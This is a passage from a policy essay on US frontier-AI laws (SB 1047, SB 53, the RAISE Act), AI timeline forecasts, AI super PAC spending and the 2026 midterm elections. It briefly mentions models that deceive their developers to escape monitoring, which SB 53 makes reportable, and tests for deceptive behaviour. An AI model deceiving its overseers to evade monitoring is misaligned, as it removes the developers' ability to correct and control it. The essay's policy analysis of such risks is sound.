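Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The bill made California the first state with a law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 calculations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 calculations |
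| Companies with the full set of duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Optional |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional |
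| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the published safety plans, whistleblower protections and a proposal for a public computing centre called CalCompute. Large developers must follow the plans they publish and may not make false statements about them. But the law sets no standard for what a plan must achieve, so a company with a modest plan can comply more easily than one with an ambitious plan.

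The bill had been stronger earlier in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed compulsory audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Although the law grew out of a report about acting before harm, the final text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies to report a stolen model or a loss of control only if someone has died or been injured. They must also report a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

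The direct costs fall on about five to eight companies, by Brookings' estimate, and most of these already published safety plans voluntarily. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the state's justice department expected to spend about $2 million a year, or roughly five cents per Californian, and planning CalCompute would cost about $2.5 million once. An incident at the law's damage threshold would cost $1 billion, so the department's yearly spending would pay for itself if the law cut the annual chance of such an incident by 0.2 percentage points. This calculation leaves out lives saved and the companies' own costs, and nobody knows whether published plans reduce the risk that much.

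### Testing the explanations for the veto

If electoral short-termism means fear of impatient voters, it explains Newsom's veto poorly. He was in his second and last term as governor, and most polls showed support for the bill. All 80 Assembly seats were on the ballot ten weeks after the Assembly voted, so if voters had been the obstacle, its members should have been more reluctant than he was. Some may have supported the bill only because they expected a veto. The bill also would have required voters to give up almost nothing, so they had little reason to punish legislators who supported it.

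A looser version of the theory is more plausible. Many people expected Newsom to run for president in 2028, and prevention earns a candidate little credit. In his veto message, he said he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days against "specific, known risks", including deepfakes. Acting on harms that voters can already see earns credit sooner. But those harms are also easier to write laws about, so an official with a longer view might have chosen the same bills.

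The evidence for industry opposition is much better. The Los Angeles Times mentioned it in the headline of its report, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Lovely reported that technology companies were lobbying the governor hard. Prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener had amended it in August in response to the industry's criticism, but did not make every change it wanted. This fits Jacobs's argument about organised groups, though it does not prove why Newsom vetoed the bill.

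Fear of losing investment is hard to separate from lobbying, because the companies warning about the damage were also the ones that would have had to comply. Newsom began the case in his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the bill's definition of a developer did not mention where a company was based, so moving to Texas might not have helped a firm that still wanted Californian customers. The California Governor's Office used the same figure to celebrate the later law in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Concern for the industry evidently did not rule out regulating it. That concern is not short-sighted in itself, since a long-term planner would also count lost jobs and tax revenue.

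Newsom's doubts about the evidence seem to have been at least partly sincere. He signed a law based on the study within four months, whereas officials often commission studies to avoid acting. The study did not settle the doubts, because it found more evidence of danger but the same wide disagreement about when, or whether, the worst harms would come. His request for better evidence therefore explains his preference for a law that gathers information over one that imposes liability better than it explains his change of mind.

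The drafting objections that Newsom stressed most in 2024 cannot have been decisive on their own, because SB 53, which he later signed, has the same features. It too covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, regardless of whether they are used in a hospital or a video game. Newsom could reasonably reply that a badly aimed duty to publish does less damage than a badly aimed duty to pay.

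SB 1047 would have required companies to judge whether a model posed an "unreasonable" risk, with heavy penalties if they broke the rules and harm followed. Bommasani and colleagues describe the tests available for making such judgements as undeveloped and improvised. Even a legislator who cared a great deal about long-term risks might have hesitated to attach large penalties to judgements that relied on those tests, an objection the governor's veto message barely touched. Supporters could answer that "reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard, which courts apply to many industries with imperfect tests.

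On balance, opposition from the companies that would have paid and real doubts about imposing liability so early explain the veto better than the electoral calendar does.

### Why SB 53 became law

Between the two decisions, the risk came to seem nearer, the proposed costs fell, and the opposition softened. A single case is not enough to fully separate the effects of these changes, but the law's contents suggest that the lower costs mattered most. Officials dropped the audits and the ban on dangerous releases, which they would have had more reason to keep if they had acted because they thought catastrophe was closer. The new evidence probably helped keep the subject under discussion, and SB 53's findings mention advances in AI models' capabilities.

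The lighter burden on companies also explains much of the change in the opposition. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Its head of policy, Jack Clark, told The Hill that the law required transparency "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, still opposed the bill in September 2025, and *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported objections from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Newsom was willing to sign the bill over these objections once the political risk was low enough.

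Federal policy had changed as well. In 2024 Newsom could point to a federal AI Safety Institute preparing guidance on national security risks. By 2025 President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's main order on AI, and Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, presented the law as a response to the lack of national standards. This let him claim credit for the country's first frontier AI law on the day he signed it, even if no disaster ever shows whether it works.

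### New York's law and the attempts to override both

New York followed a similar course with its RAISE Act. The legislature passed a strict version in June 2025 that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version, close to SB 53, and signed it that December. It lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Super PACs later spent money against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, when he ran for Congress.

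Hochul was seeking re-election in 2026 and Newsom could not run again, yet each refused a stricter bill and signed a milder one. This similarity is further evidence that the election calendar was not the main influence, though two governors are a very small sample.

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect a year later. California's first public summary of safety incidents is due from January 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether SB 53 has made anyone safer.

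A higher level of government could override both laws, which is not true of the Dutch and British ones. In June 2025 Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the law firm Fisher Phillips noted at the time. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and the privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that in late October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law and a court fight over Colorado's AI law was under way.

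The most detailed proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, the federal government would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted by Roll Call thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

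The draft was stricter than either state law, at least on audits, so federal override would not necessarily reduce prevention. The greater risk is a freeze on state laws with weak federal rules, or none, in their place. Bommasani and colleagues found that much had changed in the nine months after Newsom's veto, so three years is a long time for such a gap.

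## AI forecasts in American national politics and the 2026 midterm elections

National politicians have received the same AI forecasts as the governors of California and New York, and those forecasts grew more urgent during 2026. Some forecasters now expect major advances before the next presidential election. If officials neglect forecasts because the predicted events seem far off, the more urgent forecasts should have prompted them to act, and the November 2026 midterms were a chance to see whether voters would reward them for acting.

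### How AI timelines moved

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for the same odds was 2060. Both dates were far beyond the term of anyone in office.

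*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, brought forecasts with much nearer dates to a wide audience. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in 2027, speeds up AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an earlier blog post in which he predicted the following years reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of them.

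The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think that its authors were sure of the year. Eli Lifland, one of them, had thought a superhuman coder equally likely to arrive before or after 2030. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and reach superintelligence in 2034. They answered such reports with a correction, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, saying that they had never been confident of 2027.

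About three months later, they moved their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was the research group METR's measure of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months, rather than every 5.5.

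The project's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), appeared around August and made the dates slightly earlier. It also introduced a simpler method, based on how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. Kokotajlo's estimates were as follows:

- Engineers currently work about 2 times as fast.
- The excess over 1 doubles every five months.
- An automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast.

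The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date in the spring of 2028. But if AI makes engineers only 4% faster today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it takes nearly nine doublings and the date moves to the spring of 2030, in the next presidential term.

These forecasts also assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows and that no government slows them down, so they describe what an official could expect if she did nothing.

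OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail. OpenAI repeated the goal in September 2026. A company's goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, because an ambitious goal helps the company attract investors and staff.

### Which officials would still be in office

| Date | What is supposed to happen | President at the time | Senators whose present or newly won terms would still be running |
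|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Trump | All |
| Mid-2028 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo's median in early 2026) | Trump | All |
| Mid-2030 | Automated coder (Lifland's median in early 2026) | Winner of the 2028 election | Those elected in 2024 and 2026 |
| 2034 | Superintelligence (forecast reported in January 2026) | Winner of the 2032 election | None |

In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from the next president's term into Trump's. Members of the House elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2029, so it is no longer a long-range forecast for them either.

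An official who believes the nearer dates can no longer assume that her successor will face the problem, but she still has little hope of credit for preventing it. In the worked example, 30% credit did not cover the cost of the defences even when the danger fell within three years. Credit may be even harder to earn for preventing harm from AI. After a storm, an engineer can show how high the water rose against a flood wall, but if a safety rule stops someone from using AI to make a weapon, people may never learn that an attack was possible.

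The dates in the table also refer to abilities, not disasters. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and cause no visible harm for years, or ever, so an official who accepts the timeline can still reasonably doubt that anything will go wrong before she leaves office.

### What national politicians have said and done

Vice President JD Vance, a likely candidate for president in 2028, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might carry on. Three months earlier, at a summit in Paris, he had said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance evidently knew about the forecast, so ignorance cannot explain his position. His reply to Douthat suggests he doubted that the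 United States could solve the problem by acting alone, an objection British critics also make about cutting emissions.

In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to federal testing before release. By mid-2026, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress had spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) or about humans losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. Interest grew as the forecast dates approached, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the midterms.

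Accounts of the other possible candidates for 2028 are mostly second-hand. These positions come from a reader's comment on an essay by Herd (2026), *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed a halt to building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, until Congress passes a long list of protections. Yet she describes AI as a bubble. Senator Jon Ossoff has pressed the administration to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help. Senator Mark Kelly wants the AI industry to pay into a fund for displaced workers, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said almost nothing about AI.

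If this summary is accurate, belief in the forecasts is only loosely related to support for strict measures. Vance has read a detailed forecast and opposes slowing down, whereas Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction although she does not accept that the technology is very powerful. Her proposal also responds to things voters can already see.

### What the super PACs spent

Two networks of super PACs formed to influence AI policy before the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors.

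Public First wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit connected to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, so the gift should not be counted as campaign spending. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the AI industry.

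Published totals for the campaign differ because they include different things. The largest, $250 million in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, using White's tracker |
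| $72.3 million | AI super PACs' spending for or against candidates, from federal filings to November 6 | Gage, using a tracker by the publication Transformer |
| $50.7 million | The two main AI networks, in primaries only | Sledge |

Subtracting cryptocurrency from White's total leaves about $80 million, close to the $79 million figure. The remaining gap of about $7 million is probably because the sources count different groups as AI super PACs. A later cut-off date can't explain it, because Stan published the higher figure a day before the lower one was compiled. Together, the figures suggest that AI super PACs spent between $70 million and $80 million, about two-thirds of it in primaries.

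Of the $72.3 million, safety groups and the industry's other opponents spent $44.4 million, while groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future had announced about $100 million in backing at its launch and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

### Alex Bores's defeat

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where the candidates included Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures and about two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

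Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Bores lost despite having far more super PAC money behind him than against him. Politicians might still conclude that sponsoring an AI safety law is dangerous, as Leading the Future no doubt hoped they would.

The policy writer Anton Leicht had predicted early in the year, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026), that Bores would probably lose simply because the field was crowded, and that the super PAC would then get a visible win whatever the cause. He also noted that the attacks were giving Bores a lot of free publicity.

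The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, where it could earn a winner's goodwill but was unlikely to change the result. That month Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

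### How the candidates fared in November

Democrats won control of Congress in a landslide and gained more than 40 House seats. Gage lists how candidates fared with the AI groups' support. Leaving out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats, the results were as follows:

| | Supported by groups favouring light regulation | Supported by the Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1 of 1 won | 4 of 4 won |
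| Republicans | 0 of 6 won | 1 of 5 won |

A candidate's party predicted the result far better than their allies in the AI debate did. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Public First also supported Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who won and will represent San Francisco in Congress. San Francisco is so heavily Democratic that his victory is weak evidence of how much AI safety appeals to voters nationally.

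Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which attacked the industry's allies, targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six and Guardrails Alliance five, with Senator Jon Husted of Ohio on both lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans, which Gage warns makes the effect of the groups' spending hard to separate from the national swing.

The same problem affects an analysis in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI "boosters". Without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, this figure cannot show that supporting AI made anyone lose, because a party with many boosters will lose many of them in a bad year.

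South Carolina provides the strongest evidence that AI affected a race. According to Stan, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that rarely elects Democrats. But the advertisements connected data centres to living costs and loyalty to Trump, so even there it was hard to separate the effect of AI from that of other issues.

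White argues that super PACs get much of their power from politicians' fear of them. If so, these results should make members of Congress less afraid to regulate AI. But the results give members little reason to expect a reward for regulating it.

### The local votes on data centres

Data centres drew much clearer opposition than AI itself. On election day, local voters decided 41 ballot measures about them, and the side opposed to development won 40. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counts among these 27 approved measures that restricted or opposed data centres and 13 rejected measures that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, says the industry's opponents lost two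 measures.

Some of these measures were severe. Edgewater, Florida, for example, wrote a ban into its city charter (Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026). Others responded to specific projects already under way. Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio, so the 40 victories do not represent the whole country. However, a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed one.

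Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates quoted by Mills, said that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Their shift resembles that of US senators who turned against trade bills late in their terms. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned on hard-line positions on data centres.

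A local ban on data centers does little to reduce catastrophic risk. It may protect the town's water supply and scenery, but the developer can build elsewhere and train the same model. Only a national or international limit on computing power would slow AI development much, and no such limit was on the ballot.

### What the 56% meant

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, a figure that Gage takes from Politico. Other surveys seem to contradict it:

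| What voters were asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Was this a factor in your vote? (NBC exit poll) | 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC, October) | 3% said AI data centres |
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal, a Republican polling firm) | 1% said AI, the lowest of all the options |

These results can all be true because respondents answered different questions. A person can call each of ten issues a major factor but can choose only one as the most important. The 56% gives a good idea of how many people had a view on the subject, but it is a poor guide to how many would change their vote because of it.

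Reason describes the exit-poll question as being about "AI data centers", and CBS News likewise reports that these were a major factor for over half of voters. If that was the question, the 56% measures views on data centers and leaves out the wider dangers of AI.

Midterm voters put the economy first when asked which issues mattered most. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, asked 3,000 of them for the five issues that mattered most to their vote for Congress. Sixty per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, 39% jobs and the economy, 34% healthcare, 33% Social Security and Medicare, and 33% corruption. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, also reports that economic concerns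 came first.

Opposition to data centres did not usually override party loyalty. CBS News found that most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted for their own party. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. One explanation is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so the parties differed less on the issue. Democrats may also have run more of these advertisements in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway.

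### Distant risk or present costs

Most of the evidence suggests that voters were reacting to the present effects of data centres. Their main worry was the price of electricity, according to Reason, and others objected to the centres' water use and environmental impact. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, people called the buildings "soulless" and complained that hardly anyone worked in them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats, but that anger is hard to separate from anger about electricity bills.

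Campaign advertising had the same emphasis. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two advertisements that mentioned the industry between 2020 and 2024. Most of the 2026 advertisements connected the issue to living costs or corruption, while a smaller number warned about the dangers of AI. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies, but it fairly points out that candidates test a message before spending heavily on it. Their choices suggest that messages about electricity bills tested better than warnings of catastrophe. However, campaign staff from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages about data centres were performing badly.

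Jobs are a less clear case, because much of the fear concerned the future. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they worried about spending years learning a trade and going into debt, only for AI to take the work. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, heard similar fears from students who were skilled programmers. These voters took a long-range forecast about their own careers seriously and, like the Finns who accepted a delay of five to ten years, were not thinking only about the next election.

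Few candidates raised catastrophic risk with voters in the midterms, so the results don't show that voters dismiss it. Herd cites a June 2026 poll by the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute in which respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by roughly ten to one. People support action when an interviewer raises the subject, but rank other problems higher when they choose the issues themselves.

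### Turning forecasts into political plans

In *Powerless Predictions*, written about a month after *AI 2027* came out, Leicht attributes part of the problem to the people who make and spread the forecasts. Leicht describes a gap between skilled forecasters and the groups that lobby for AI policy. Forecasters publish detailed accounts of how the technology may develop, and lobbyists write proposals, but hardly anyone works out what a forecast implies for political strategy.

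He gives several examples from 2023 and 2024. Advocates of safety rules did not foresee that growing commercial use of AI would make governments less willing to restrain it. They relied on computing-power thresholds that soon became less precise, and he thinks this contributed to the veto of SB 1047. They also tied their cause closely to one party, and Biden's executive order on AI did not survive the change of president.

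As a remedy, he proposes that each organisation bet on one forecast. A group that expects AI to take jobs before it causes a catastrophe should build alliances with unions and prepare laws to help displaced workers, so that politicians already know and trust the group when the layoffs come. If the layoffs never come, the group may become irrelevant, but the movement as a whole will be ready for most outcomes because other groups will have bet on different ones.

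This case looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because Leicht picks out developments that advocates missed and says less about those that nobody could have predicted. A narrow bet is also riskier when forecasts change as quickly as they did in 2026. An organisation that had planned around Kokotajlo's dates in January would have found by spring that it had about a year and a half less to prepare. The Dutch flood programme keeps its plans adjustable, but it has a permanent public fund, which no AI group has.

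### The time between elections

Leicht expected Congress to be deadlocked until the midterms, because a party that plans to campaign on an issue has little reason to settle it first. Democrats in particular could expect better terms and more credit if they waited for the next Congress. The best opportunity would come after new members took their seats in January 2027 and would close late that year, when presidential candidates began to prepare for the primaries.

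During the primaries, candidates will want to stand out from others in their own party. Leicht expects Republican rivals to attack Vance over the administration's record on AI, and Democratic moderates and populists to argue over how hard to be on the industry. A compromise would deprive all of them of a useful campaign issue. On this account, which describes a different problem from electoral short-termism, elections obstruct policy even when voters want action, because politicians gain more from arguing about AI than from passing a law.

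Leicht correctly predicted deadlock and foresaw that general political conditions would obscure the signal from the midterms. He wrongly assumed that majorities in Congress would remain thin. The Democrats' large majority makes it easier to pass a bill, but Trump can veto it until January 2029. Leicht thought a veto unlikely because it would embarrass Vance, but he was imagining a bipartisan compromise rather than a Democratic bill.

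The opportunity may also be narrower than Leicht suggests. Senators elected in 2022 will enter the last two years of their terms in January 2027, the stage at which senators became less willing to support trade bills. If OpenAI meets its target, it will have an automated researcher in March 2028, in the middle of the primaries, when Leicht thinks legislation will be hardest to pass.

He does not expect the resulting law to be especially good, because members will want to show that they have done something and the details will depend on bargaining. He therefore advises people who worry about advanced AI to attach their proposals to subjects that already interest voters. A bill on child safety, for example, could require tests for deceptive behaviour as well as limits on what children can see. The midterm results support this advice, because voters cared most about harms they could connect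 to their own lives.

### What a missed date costs

Forecasters who give near dates risk being wrong in public. Leicht partly blames exaggerated claims about near-term harm for safety advocates' loss of credibility after 2023. Forecasters can lose credibility even without exaggerating. When *AI 2027*'s dates were revised, newspapers presented the later dates as a retreat, although its forecasters had never been sure of 2027. The correction probably reached far fewer readers.

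Anyone who forecasts honestly will miss some dates. If Kokotajlo's median date is well judged, there is a 50% chance that it will pass without an automated coder. Suppose an official thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist, and that an alarmist's date passes without the predicted event 95% of the time. After one miss, her confidence that the forecaster is well informed should fall from 50% to about 34%, and after a second to about 22%. She should become more doubtful but keep listening. In practice, a politician who had supported an expensive measure because of the date might be less patient, since her opponents would remind voters of the miss.

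Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing probabilities and grading their past predictions. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and later raised this to 70–90%. It also admits to clear misses, including its prediction that China would merge its main AI projects by mid-2026. Officials can check this record, but few will have time to, and a headline that gives a single year will reach more people.

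Vague warnings are safer for forecasters, but without a date, an official cannot tell whether to act before the next budget or wait ten years. Measures worth having on any timeline, such as the incident reports required by SB 53, avoid some of this difficulty because nobody has to defend a particular year to justify them.

### Waiting for danger that people can see

Herd doubts that better forecasts will move politicians much. He argues that people seldom extrapolate trends but respond once a danger becomes obvious. In January 2020, governments might have seemed unlikely ever to act on COVID-19, but within weeks they had closed schools and borders. He sees the same pattern in the US government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The government had shown little interest in AI risk until then, but it acted "immediately and strongly, if capriciously".

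Herd concludes that advocates should concentrate on who becomes president. A president can restrict AI companies quickly and without a new law, and Herd expects public concern to rise as people encounter more capable systems. He therefore sees the 2028 primaries as the best opportunity, while Leicht sees them as the end of one. They differ because Leicht wants a law, which requires compromise, while Herd wants a leader who will act when the danger appears.

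One reader who replied to Herd thought he had overestimated the public's interest. The reader wrote that every successful politician has met many groups who think their cause matters most, and has learned to ignore them. The reader added that job losses might not help either, because politicians could turn them into an argument about immigration. Herd conceded that AI was not yet a leading concern and might not become one before the primaries.

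The COVID-19 comparison is also less encouraging than Herd suggests. Governments acted quickly in 2020, but by then the virus had already spread, and better preparation would have had to begin years earlier. If an AI system caused a disaster in 2029, a frightened president could impose rules within days, but those rules could not undo the harm. Herd acknowledges the problem, admitting that it feels strange to hope for faster AI progress so that enough voters will have seen what it can do before they choose the candidates.
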